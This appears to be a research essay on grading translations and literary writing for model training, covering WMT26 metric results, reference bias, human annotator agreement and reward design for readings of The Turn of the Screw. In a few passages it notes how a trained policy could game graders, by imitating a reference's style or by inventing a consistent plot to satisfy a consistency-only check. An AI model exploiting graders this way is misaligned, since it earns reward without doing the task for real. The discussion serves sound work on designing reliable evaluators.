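Two of the overview papers in the programme of *WMT26*, the October 2026 conference, bear on this question. The one by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues covers the "contrastive" human evaluation of the translation systems, in which annotators score several translations of the same text together. The one by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues covers the automatic graders. Its subtitle gives the main conclusion, that compact open models are competitive evaluators. This fits Guttmann and colleagues' finding that small open models can rank systems better than trained metrics do.

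*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, includes some of the second paper's results. These cover the eight language pairs that the organizers prioritized.

| Grader | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BLEU on word pieces (spBLEU) | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
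| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

As in 2025, the best language models ranked systems most accurately, and chrF was not far behind. But the simple metrics no longer led on single passages. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol beat chrF there by more than 0.13 without using a reference, and BERTScore fell from third place in 2025 to near the bottom.

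In the Tencent team's table, gemba-poly did worse than chrF on both measures, which contradicts the team's conclusion that all the graders based on language models clearly outperform the conventional metrics. Tencent's own rubric-based grader, TransRubric, uses Gemini 3.6 Flash and scored 0.920 for systems and 0.744 for passages. These scores are close to the official Gemini entry's, so the rubric made little difference.

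The 2026 results don't prove that references have become unnecessary, because the references had changed too. WMT (2026) announced that independent human translations had been replaced by machine translations, either corrected by people or programs or chosen by a program from several versions. A reference that starts as one system's output may favour that system and others like it, so the graders that use references may have been at a disadvantage that they didn't have in 2025.

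The measure for single passages had also changed. The new one checks how well the gaps between a grader's scores for pairs of translations correlate with the gaps between the annotators' scores. If an annotator gives two versions 85 and 83, a grader that scores them equally is off by only two points, whereas the 2025 measure would have counted a full error. If frequent ties explain the language models' poor results in 2025, this change alone would improve their position. The language models were also newer than those tested in 2025, and the published comparison can't separate these causes.

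The machine-made references provided unusually direct evidence of reference bias. Kanojia and colleagues built references for 16 language pairs by choosing among the outputs of seven models, and GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the final set. When they used chrF to score the competing translation systems against these references, GPT-5.5 came first, but human judges ranked it eighth. It may have had other advantages with chrF, but the most obvious explanation is that it wrote nearly a quarter of the references.

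The machine-made references worked about as well as human ones for ranking the systems overall. On 1,363 passages that also had an independent human translation, chrF's ranking of 30 systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.83 when it used the machine-made references and 0.82 when it used the human translation. References can therefore be accurate on average and still greatly favour their author. In training, a policy whose style happens to match the references would have the same advantage, and other policies could gain reward by imitating that style.

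One way to benefit from a reference is to let the grader consult it without requiring a match. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a translation system whose developers had a language model score its outputs from 1 to 5. The developers told the model to judge each output against the source, treat any reference only as additional evidence, and not penalize legitimate differences from it. Such instructions could let a grader use the expert's "Friday" to catch "Monday" and still accept "postponed", but they don't guarantee it. The strongest evidence that a reference can help a language model without making it depend on similarity to the reference is TASER's improvement in 2025, and that came from good human references.

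### Literary translation

One translator's version should be least adequate as a standard for literary translation, because two translators of the same novel can choose different rhythms, registers and images on every page, and critics may admire both.

For *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*, Thai and colleagues (2022) collected paragraphs from foreign novels with human and machine translations into English. Expert readers preferred the human version 84% of the time. The automatic metrics of the time, including leading trained ones, didn't correlate with these preferences. The readers objected to mistranslations, but also to inconsistent style and breaks in the flow between sentences, which a metric that compares words or single sentences can easily miss.

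Those translation systems are now out of date. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) tested language models and introduced LITEVAL-CORPUS, which contains over 2,000 translated paragraphs in four language pairs, including published human translations and the outputs of nine models. The paper measured how often each evaluation method rated the human translation above the machine ones.

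Students who marked errors with MQM rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than machine translations. Judges recognized the human translation 80% to 100% of the time when they picked the best and worst of several versions, but automatic metrics identified it at most 20% of the time. The machine versions tended to be more literal and less varied than the human ones.

These results depend on the published translation being the better one, which is likely for most of the texts but not certain for every paragraph. They also support the use of comparisons, since judges who saw the versions side by side recognized qualities that were missing from a list of errors. A literary reference might still help a grader catch a misread sentence or an omitted image. But a grader that rewards likeness to one published translation can score a second published translation lower than a literal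 machine version that shares more of the first translator's words.

Many classics already have several published translations, so developers can sometimes collect more than one expert's version without commissioning any. *Learning from Many Voices*, a 2026 paper in the *WMT26* programme, uses multiple human references together with synthetic ones to train literary translation models.

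## How far qualified judges agree, and what their disagreement means

Suppose two professional translators score "They postponed the meeting to Friday", translated from French. One gives it 95 out of 100 and the other gives it 75. The lower score may be a slip by a tired translator, in which case averaging more scores will bring the result closer to what careful judges would say. Or the translator may consistently prefer wording closer to the French, in which case the average of 85 hides a real difference. We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right.

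Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, distinguish three kinds of noise in judges' scores, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise means some judges are stricter than others about everything. Pattern noise means a judge is stricter than others about particular kinds of work, as when a grant reviewer is always hard on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise means the same judge would give the same work a different score on another day.

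Level noise does little harm in GRPO if one judge scores the whole group of outputs, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Occasion noise is error. Pattern noise is harder to deal with because it includes taste, and calling taste "noise" assumes the judges should agree.

### Telling noise from a real difference

A researcher can show a judge the same output twice without saying so. If the score changes, the change can't reflect a settled preference. But a judge who remembers the output may repeat the old score, and one who thinks *vendredi* (French for Friday) means Monday will make the same mistake both times.

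Clearer instructions help if judges understand the task differently. One translator may use 75 for a good translation and another for a barely usable one, and defining the scale would remove that disagreement. But higher agreement is not always an improvement. An instruction to prefer the active voice would also raise agreement, but only by making judges ignore their own taste.

Judges can also give reasons for their scores, which help distinguish errors, such as misreading *vendredi*, from matters of taste, such as preferring a quiet ending. But judges may score on impulse and think of a reason afterwards.

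Finally, researchers can look for groups of judges who agree among themselves. Suppose some editors want the sister in the coat story to leave the door shut. If the same editors also prefer unresolved endings in twenty other stories, they probably share a taste, since random errors wouldn't keep dividing people the same way. The groups have to appear again in scores for new outputs, because a search through a small set of scores will usually find some grouping by chance. Even a stable group may reflect a shared misconception.

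### The same translation, scored twice

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried both repeat judgments and clearer instructions on translations from English into Japanese. Their protocol is a version of Error Span Annotation (ESA) in which annotators see several translations of a document side by side. The guidelines define score ranges, such as 85 or more for a complete and natural translation and 65 to 80 for a good one with minor inaccuracies.

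In the main experiment, two groups of professional translators separately scored nine machine translations and one human translation of each of 97 passages. Some translations appeared twice. The table shows the average gap in points between two translators' scores for the same translation, and between one translator's two scores for the same translation.

| Translations shown together | Gap between two annotators | Gap with oneself | Seconds per passage | Rank of the human translation |
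|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 78 | 5th |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 55 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 54 | 3rd |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 59 | 3rd |

Showing annotators three translations together reduced their disagreement from 20 points to 17. With three shown, two professionals still typically differed over a single translation by almost as much as the best system (average score 83.2) differed from the worst (64.5). Most of the improvement disappeared when annotators saw four translations. Some of it may also come from annotators spacing their scores less widely, since the average gap between the scores of different translations shrank too.

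A smaller experiment tested the new guidelines and interface with only one translation on the screen. The gap between annotators fell from 15.9 points under the old protocol to 13.4, while the gap between an annotator's own repeated scores hardly changed (5.9 and 5.5). About a sixth of the disagreement between annotators therefore seems to have come from different readings of the old instructions. This experiment used different annotators and fewer systems, so its reductions can't be added to those from the main experiment.

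The gap with oneself gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining disagreement is occasion noise. If the differences follow a bell curve, their squares add up, and the share with three translations shown is

10.5² / 17.0² = 110 / 289 ≈ 38%

The other 62% would come from stable differences between the annotators. The true share of occasion noise may be higher, because annotators were able to return to earlier screens and may have remembered their first scores. Stable differences also include varying strictness and repeated mistakes, so 62% is an upper limit on the share due to legitimate preferences.

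The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw each version alone and third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialized translation model, when they saw three together. Comparing versions may have helped annotators appreciate the human translator's choices. But the change in rank is weak evidence for this, because the human translation scored only one point below third place when annotators saw it alone.

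### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight creative writing experts how they would evaluate a short story and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and trained writers, applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and for each of these, three language models each wrote a story of about the same length from a one-sentence plot summary. Three experts judged each story.

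On ten of the 14 tests, the experts' agreement had a kappa between 0.27 and 0.41. Kappa was lowest for whether the story was coherent and whether it balanced scenes with summary (0.27 each), and highest for original themes and rhetorical complexity (0.66 each). The average was 0.41. The experts answered specific questions and had written explanations of what each one meant, so vague instructions are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

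The experts agreed much better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, partly because some slips cancel out when 14 answers are added up. The choice of stories also raised the correlation. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, while the AI stories, written by models from 2023 or earlier, passed between 9% and 30%. Two judges who can tell these groups apart will produce a high correlation even if they disagree about the stories within each group. The result is good evidence that experts can distinguish very good stories from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories is better.

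The experts gave a written reason for every verdict. One failed an AI story for originality because it used clichés such as reality hitting a character "like a tidal wave", a reason anyone can verify. Another complained that a story's events felt "arbitrary, almost random". That complaint is harder to settle because a defender could call the randomness deliberate.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers mark whether phrases in fiction were novel and whether they fitted their context. Agreement was 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, measured by "free-marginal" kappa, which assumes that two judges answering yes or no would agree half the time by luck. The novelty score therefore corresponds to raw agreement of 89%. But the writers called only 7% of phrases novel, and two people who each picked 7% at random would agree about 87% of the time.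 An ordinary kappa for novelty, which accounts for this, would be below 0.2.

 

Saakyan and colleagues avoided ordinary kappa because the writers agreed that most phrases were unremarkable, and this agreement is weak evidence that they would pick out the same striking ones.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 writers from leading US writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated members of the public. Trained writers and language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

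When the AI passages came from ordinary prompting, agreement among the trained writers had a kappa of 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 among the general readers. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on each of 30 authors' complete works. The table shows the results for quality, with the paper's odds ratios converted into approximate percentages.

| AI passages from | Readers | Chose the AI passage | Kappa |
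|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompting | General readers | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

The public and the trained writers had opposite preferences about the prompted passages. A reward model trained on the public's choices would have learned to favour writing that most trained writers rejected. Averaging the two groups' choices would have hidden this disagreement, and the public's view would have dominated because there were 516 public readers and only 28 trained writers.

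The trained writers' agreement on the fine-tuned passages is the best evidence here of a shared standard. On the prompted passages, they could have agreed by recognizing and rejecting AI prose. But on the fine-tuned ones, they chose the AI passage 58% of the time, so a consistent preference for AI or human prose can't explain their kappa of 0.67. They must have largely agreed on which AI passages were better than the human passages they were paired with.

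The general readers' low agreement is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to diverse tastes, but careless reading would produce the same figures, and the reported results include no repeat judgments that could distinguish the two explanations. The readers weren't all choosing at random, since a 70% preference over thousands of choices is very unlikely to be luck. But they leaned their way much more loosely than the other group, whose members mostly agreed, so they don't seem to share a common taste.

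Whether experts and the public disagreed also depended on the texts. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to the human writers' work, so a developer can't assume that they will always want different things.

### A set of weights for each reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for groups of readers without defining the groups in advance. They combined five earlier datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and synopses and 101 readers, from business students and crowd workers to literary critics. A program measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and changes of mood.

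Their starting point is that a reader's opinion of a text is a weighted sum of its features:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the features and w₁ to w₁₇ are one reader's weights. Suppose only two features matter. The ladder story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for rhetorical variety, and the coat story scores 0.5 and 0.9. A reader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the ladder story 0.80 and the coat story 0.58. A reader with the weights reversed gives the ladder story 0.50 and the coat story 0.82. Both readers agree on the feature scores, and neither has made a mistake.

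Marco and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict which of two texts that person had rated higher. They used a method that can also capture combinations of features because it predicted choices better than a simple sum of features. They then measured how much each classifier relied on each feature, treated these figures as the reader's weights, and sorted the readers into two clusters.

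Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one of two clusters, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other, where range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood mattered more. Literature students were split between the two. The clusters largely matched expertise, even though the clustering method had no information about it.

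However, the experts and the lay readers read different texts. The business students compared synopses by ordinary people with those of a small language model, while one group of experts compared *New Yorker* stories with AI versions (the stories from *Art or Artifice?*). A feature can only help to predict choices if it varies among the texts a reader saw, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Having both groups read the same stories, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did with their passages, would settle this.

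The approach is still useful for a grader, because a developer can inspect the weights and ask whether a reader's preference has a recognizable basis. But the 17 features leave out much of what people value in fiction, including allusions to other works and how absorbing a story is. The weights also show only which features correlate with a preference, not which ones cause it.

### Essays, arguments and peer review

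Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) hoped to bring judges of college applicants into closer agreement by finding out why they differed. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, they had a large number of judges grade the same set of student papers. More than half the variability in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers, but a figure that combines the two can't show how much agreement would be desirable. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers, argues that they call for a new interpretation of the 1961 study.

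An earlier study also shows why clusters need checking. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed the scores that 20 readers gave 38 essays, looking for readers whose scores rose and fell together. They found considerable agreement among all the readers, plus three weak groups, which they said might be "schools of thought" about good writing or might be due to chance.

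Agreement on arguments and research is often lower still. Spangher and colleagues collected published figures on human agreement for their study of which concepts models can convey in words. They list Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) and Falk and Lapesa (2022) for argument quality, and Kravitz and colleagues (2010) and Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) for peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, combines results from 48 studies.

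| Judgement | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of an argument (Wachsmuth and colleagues) | 7 raters | alpha of 0.22 at most |
| Quality of arguments in comments (Falk and Lapesa) | 84 comments | weighted kappa of 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Whether to reject a manuscript (Kravitz and colleagues) | 5,881 reviews | kappa of 0.11 |
| Reviews of journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 19,443 manuscripts | mean kappa of 0.17 |

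Bornmann and colleagues also found that larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so small studies with impressive figures deserve some suspicion.

Training and instructions affect how far judges agree. Spangher and colleagues note that almost all the high figures in their collection come from trained people applying a fixed set of definitions. For example, three trained coders identified parody in television scenes with an alpha of 0.82. By contrast, when 332 people watched the satirist Stephen Colbert, whether they thought he was sincere depended on their politics. This division between groups was stable, but at least some of the viewers were wrong about what Colbert meant. Judgments that cluster by group therefore prove that a disagreement is systematic, but one side may still be wrong.

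In the largest recent study of reviewers, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications from four Norwegian funders. Disagreement was about 6% lower among reviewers who examined an application in depth. But it was about 15% higher among reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject, which the researchers had not expected. Specialists may notice more to disagree about. Expertise therefore doesn't reliably bring agreement, even though trained writers agreed about fiction much more than the public did.

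Differences in how much reviewers generally disagreed with their colleagues explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Over half remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for the application, the reviewer, the programme and the funder. The unexplained part includes both differences in taste and occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgement from one occasion to the next. Separating the two would require the same people to review the same applications again.

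### What a ceiling on agreement means

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a grader could reach. This is usually wrong, because a grader can match one judge more often than a second judge does. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 70% of judges prefer the same one. Two judges chosen at random agree when both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens

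0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. A grader that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random judge 70% of the time. It does better than the second judge because it never votes with the minority.

The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the highest share of individual choices a grader can match. Annotators of the Anthropic comparisons agreed about 63% of the time. If judges split about 75 to 25 on every pair, they would agree at that rate, and a grader that always picked the majority's choice would match about 75% of individual choices. Judges would also agree at that rate if they were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, but then no grader without information about the individual judge could match more than about 63%. Working out the limit requires several judgements of each pair.

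The same reasoning applies to scores. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an opinion that all judges share, the judge's own taste and a random slip, and that these contribute 4, 3 and 3 units of variance. The correlations are then:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two different judges | 0.40 |
| One judge on two occasions | 0.70 |
| Perfect grader of the shared opinion, against one judge | 0.63 |
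| Perfect grader of one judge's lasting opinion, against that judge | 0.84 |
| Perfect grader of the shared opinion, against the average of ten judges | 0.93 |

The first correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, 4/10, and the third is the square root of that. A grader that predicts the shared opinion agrees with a judge more closely than a second judge does, because it adds no errors or personal tastes of its own. A grader trained on one person's scores can do better still by learning that person's taste, up to a limit that depends on how consistent the person is.

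This helps explain why one of Guttmann and colleagues' small models matched human rankings of translation systems better than a second human annotator did. The model may have learned preferences the annotators share, including any for literal wording, so the result doesn't show that it judges translation better than a professional.

The last row of the table shows what averaging does. It removes the slips and the individual tastes together, and the correlation rises in the same way whichever of them was larger. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k judges, where r is the reliability of one, is

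R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the Norwegian funders whose figures the study reports in full, r was between 0.18 and 0.29, and reaching the usual standard of 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. A panel of that size gives a reliable estimate of average opinion, but that doesn't establish whether a grader should reproduce the average.

### Why low agreement doesn't make all answers equally good

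Experts may disagree about which output is better because some of them are wrong, so their disagreement doesn't show that the outputs are equally good and should get the same reward. Spangher and colleagues list a study by Baxt and colleagues (1998), who sent reviewers a made-up manuscript with deliberate errors. Of 203 reviewers, 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The reviewers' verdicts weren't equally valid, and a majority vote would have sided with those who missed the error.

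Judges who agree little with one another can also show a consistent preference as a group. On prompted passages, the general readers' agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.08), but together they clearly favoured the AI passages.

Finally, agreement falls when the outputs are closer in quality, even if the judges are just as careful. In the example with scores, the shared opinion contributed 4 of the 10 units of variance. If a developer removes the weakest outputs and that contribution drops to 1, the correlation between two judges falls from 0.40 to 1/7, or about 0.14. Hesselberg and colleagues make the same point about grant applications: reviews in a field can have low reliability simply because the applications are similarly good.

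Agreement between judges will fall during training if the policy improves. Early on, judges compare good translations with bad ones and mostly agree. Later, they compare good translations with slightly different good ones, and kappa drops. A developer who sees the drop can mix in a few outputs with known errors, such as a translation that gives the wrong day for a meeting. If the judges still reject those, they are probably disagreeing about small differences or taste. If they accept them, the judges have become unreliable, and the developer shouldn't treat their disagreement as a sign that every answer is acceptable.

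## Literary interpretation, where valid answers can contradict each other

Judges who prefer different translations of a sentence can usually accept each other's choice, but critics who disagree about what happens in a story often can't, because their readings contradict each other. Even so, both critics may argue well enough that a competent judge would give both essays a high mark.

Henry James's 1898 novella *The Turn of the Screw* is a famous case. A young governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, at a country house. She starts seeing a strange man and woman and decides they are the ghosts of the valet Peter Quint and the previous governess, Miss Jessel, who have come for the children. In the last scene, Miles dies in her arms. According to Seaton's *The Turn of the Screw and Edmund Wilson* (2014), early readers assumed the ghosts were real. In 1934, the critic Edmund Wilson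 argued that they were "hallucinations of the governess", whom he considered sexually repressed (published in Spanish as *Otra vuelta a Otra vuelta de tuerca*, Wilson, 1977).

Quint is either at the window or he isn't, so an essay that takes a middle position would be wrong under both readings. More context would usually show whether "My teacher is nice" is about a man or a woman, but here the reader already has the whole text. Since the 1970s, many critics have held that James wrote the story so that the question can't be settled. This is a third reading rather than a compromise, because it implies that supporters of the other two claim too much.

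### The same scenes, read two ways

Both sides rely on largely the same scenes, as the table shows.

| Scene | If the ghosts are real | If the governess imagines them |
|---|---|---|
| She is daydreaming about meeting her employer when a man appears on a tower | She sees at once that he isn't the man she hoped for | Her wish has produced the vision |
| She describes the man, and the housekeeper, Mrs. Grose, recognizes Quint | She had never seen or heard of Quint | Mrs. Grose had hinted at another man |
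| She points out Miss Jessel across a lake, and Mrs. Grose sees nobody | Ghosts can choose who sees them | Nobody is there |
| Flora's foul language convinces Mrs. Grose | The dead have corrupted the child | Flora learned the words from the servants when they were alive |
| Miles looks where she points, sees nothing and dies | He dies as the ghost loses its hold on him | She has frightened him to death |

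The second scene is the hardest for Wilson to explain. The governess describes a man with curly red hair, a long pale face, small whiskers and borrowed clothes before she learns that he was Quint and that Quint is dead. Wilson replies that she already had a clue. In an earlier conversation, she says that her employer seems to like his governesses "young and pretty". Mrs. Grose answers "Oh, he *did*", then hastily explains that she meant the master. Wilson takes this as a slip about another man. He adds that the employer is handsome and the ghost has good features and wears the employer's clothes, so the governess may have confused the two. This explains why she might imagine a second man, but not how she got his hair and whiskers right.

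The lake scene is weaker evidence for Wilson's reading than it looks. A reply in *Partisan Review* (1949) points out that ghosts throughout literature have appeared only to certain people. We would therefore expect Mrs. Grose not to see Miss Jessel on either reading.

Wilson's account of the ending depends on the governess saying "There, there!" after Miles cries "Where?" She believes she has driven the ghost away, but Wilson suggests that Miles takes her words as an answer and dies of fright. But just before that, Miles had asked whether "she" was there, apparently meaning Miss Jessel. Wilson explains this by saying that Flora had told Miles about the lake. James never shows that conversation, and the governess had wanted to keep the children apart, but she learns that they had breakfast together that morning, so Wilson's explanation is possible but unproved.

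### Hirsch, Fish and Eco on what makes a reading right

Literary theorists disagree about whether such a dispute has a right answer. E. D. Hirsch, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), holds that a text means what its author meant by it, and that this meaning doesn't change, although critics can only work out which account of it is most probable. Hirsch separates meaning from significance, which can differ for every reader. Significance is how the meaning relates to something else, such as a reader's own life or a later political debate.

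Hirsch's best-known example is Wordsworth's poem "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", which ends with a dead girl carried round by the turning earth among rocks and trees. Cleanth Brooks read the ending as horror at her lifelessness, and F. W. Bateson read it as comfort, because she has joined a living nature. Hirsch argued that the two readings are incompatible but that both fit the words, so he relied on Wordsworth's known outlook to judge Bateson's more probable.

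Hirsch would therefore allow an answer key with one entry for a work's meaning, though nobody may know for certain what that meaning is. The evidence about James supports both readings of his novella. Seaton notes that James claimed to have written a ghost story, and in 1895 James had written down an anecdote about dead servants haunting children. Wilson cites a preface in which James distinguishes the governess's record of strange events from her explanation of them. He also notes that James's collected edition leaves the novella out of the volume of ghost stories and places it next to a tale about a pathological liar.

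A developer can't solve this by using the probabilities as rewards. If the reward were 0.7 for an essay arguing that the ghosts are real and 0.3 for one arguing that they are hallucinations, a policy would get the most reward by always arguing that they are real.

In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Stanley Fish argues that readers learn what to notice, and what counts as evidence, from the community that trained them. Fish once told students of religious poetry that a list of linguists' names on the blackboard was a poem, and they found religious symbols in it. Communities still reject some readings. Fish agrees that critics would reject a reading of William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily" as a story about Eskimos, but he thinks they might reconsider if someone found a letter in which Faulkner said he believed he was an Eskimo changeling.

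For Fish, an answer key could only record what a particular community accepts at a particular time. A key to James from 1900 would have included only readings in which the ghosts are real, while a modern one would also include Wilson's reading. A developer following Fish would have to choose the community, much as users of Gordon and colleagues' system choose a jury. The drawback is that a grader trained on the earliest reviews would have marked Wilson's essay as wrong.

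In *The Limits of Interpretation* (1990), Umberto Eco takes a position between these two. He doubts that any rule can identify the best reading, but thinks a text can rule out bad ones. A guess about one passage has to fit the rest of the text, a test he traces back to Augustine. Eco would therefore allow a list of wrong answers rather than right ones. The list would include the claim that the governess never leaves London, but neither of the two main readings of James.

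### Readers who miss the plain sense

I. A. Richards provided early evidence that some unusual readings are mistakes. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), he gave poems without their authors' names to readers, mostly Cambridge students, and collected their written comments. Many failed to understand the plain sense of the poem. Others reacted to private memories or brought ready-made feelings to it. A grader that treated every such comment as a valid reading would reward misunderstandings of the text.

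Richards decided for himself which comments were misreadings, and the book doesn't measure whether other experts would have agreed. Removing the names also took away information that Hirsch would consider essential, so the exercise itself may have caused some mistakes. That explanation is less likely where readers misunderstood what a sentence said.

### What current tests cover

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests literary reading with an answer key. Its 1,331 multiple-choice questions are about close reading, which means building an argument from a text's details. The correct answers come from 49 student essays in an introductory literature course, excluding essays with grades below 80%. Language models extracted these answers and wrote most of the wrong options. The course instructor checked that each correct answer could have three less reasonable alternatives.

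The course taught close reading in six steps: paraphrase, observe, contextualize, analyze, argue and reflect. The questions cover observing features of style, finding relevant context and connecting the two. They leave out the argument, partly because the exams were too short for it. A question about the tower scene in James's *The Turn of the Screw* could ask what the setting contributes. If the answer key came from a good essay that follows Wilson in reading the ghosts as the governess's hallucinations, an equally good answer that treats them as real could appear only as a wrong option.

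Three doctoral students in the humanities each answered part of the test. All three got at least 94% of the questions about where a feature occurs right. On questions about which feature matters most, one got 75% right and the other two got none. The samples are tiny, but the gap is plausible because a feature's importance depends on how the reader interprets the text, and its location does not. Agreement between the students, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. It was higher within one department than across two, which is consistent with Fish's view that communities of readers shape interpretation.

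Sui and colleagues report that people beat the models on 10 of the 11 question types, but this compares the best of the three people on each type with the best model. On average, the three people scored 65.6%, while the best model, Phi-4, scored 69.7%. The models are also old now, so the results are better evidence about the questions than about what AI can do.

Experts agree more on whether a narrator gives cause for doubt. For *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025), ten people who had or were studying for English degrees labelled 817 short first-person texts for three kinds of unreliability. About 500 of the texts were extracts from fiction, and at least two people labelled each text.

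| Kind of unreliability | What the annotators looked for | Kappa | Best model's average score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the narrator's own words | Hedging, memory gaps, contradictions | 0.75 | 64 |
| Compared with another view | Another character's contradiction, or an unreliable past self | 0.71 | 36 |
| Compared with familiar character types | A naïf, madman, rogue or clown | 0.73 | 31 |

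This agreement is much higher than most of the figures for literary quality in the previous section. But the annotators had definitions and examples, and no text was longer than 1,050 tokens. They also assumed a narrator was reliable until they found a sign otherwise. When they disagreed, they discussed the text and settled on one label, so the final data can't represent two interpretations that persist after discussion.

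The labels also don't settle whether the ghosts are real, the question that divides James's critics. Mrs. Grose contradicts the governess at the lake, which is enough for the second kind of unreliability. Someone who believes in the ghosts could apply the same label, since it means only that there is a reason to doubt the narrator, not that she is wrong. Brei and colleagues therefore show that experts can agree on the evidence, but not whether they would agree on how to interpret a whole novel.

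### Grading the support for a reading

If experts agree more about evidence than about conclusions, a grader could score the evidence. Suppose it measures three things: the share of quotations that are accurate and in context (A), the share of contrary passages that the essay explains (C), and the share of its inferences that are sound (S). The reward could be

reward = A × C × S

Each essay in this example has five quotations, five inferences and a list of four contrary passages. Multiplying the scores for quotations and inferences prevents an essay from making up for invented quotations with good reasoning. Supporters of rival readings should supply the contrary passages, since an essay's author has an incentive to leave them out.

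The essay arguing that the ghosts are real quotes accurately. It explains why Mrs. Grose, Flora and Miles see nothing by citing ghosts' traditional power to choose who sees them. However, it doesn't address the governess's daydream before the first sighting. It also argues that she must be right because Douglas, who reads her manuscript aloud in the opening scene, admired her. His admiration doesn't show that she was right, since he met her long after the events and says he liked her very much.

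The essay arguing for hallucinations addresses all four passages on its list, including the recognition of Quint. However, it says Mrs. Grose called Quint a man who liked women "young and pretty", when in James the governess says those words about her employer. A program searching James for the phrase would find it and miss the error. Wilson's essay, at least in Spanish, contains a similar mistake. The hallucination essay also wrongly attributes the red hair to a hint about another man.

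A third essay claims that Quint is alive and keeps breaking in. It accurately quotes the governess's initial suspicion of an intruder, and it can explain why the man had vanished by the time she ran outside. But it ignores that Mrs. Grose says Quint is dead, that she doesn't see Miss Jessel, and that Miles sees nobody when he looks at the window.

| Essay | A | C | S | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
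| The ghosts are real | 5/5 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.60 | +0.6 |
| The governess imagines them | 4/5 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.64 | +0.8 |
| Quint is alive | 5/5 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.10 | −1.4 |

GRPO would make both good essays more likely, although they contradict each other. The gap of 0.04 between them comes from a misquotation and an omission, not a preference for either conclusion. But if the group contained only those two essays, GRPO would turn the gap into advantages of −1 and +1. A developer could avoid this by naming the reading in the prompt, so that each essay is compared only with others that argue for the same reading.

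Hirsch's approach would add James's own statements to the list of contrary evidence, and Fish's would make the choice of judges part of the standard. Scoring contrary passages is already close to Eco's test. None of these methods rewards originality, so a dull essay that covers every objection could score higher than one that changes how people read the story.

### Can a fluent essay defend anything?

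One objection is that a skilled writer can find support for any thesis. The essay about a living Quint is a good test, because its author can defend it by inventing a plot. In this plot, Mrs. Grose lied about Quint's death and only pretended not to see Miss Jessel, who is also alive. Miles was pretending too when he looked at the window. The plot explains each contrary passage without flatly contradicting James's words, because characters can lie.

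If the judge accepts every step that the text doesn't rule out, C and S both rise to 1, so the essay gets a reward of 1.00 and outscores both good essays. The objection is therefore correct about any grader that checks only for consistency.

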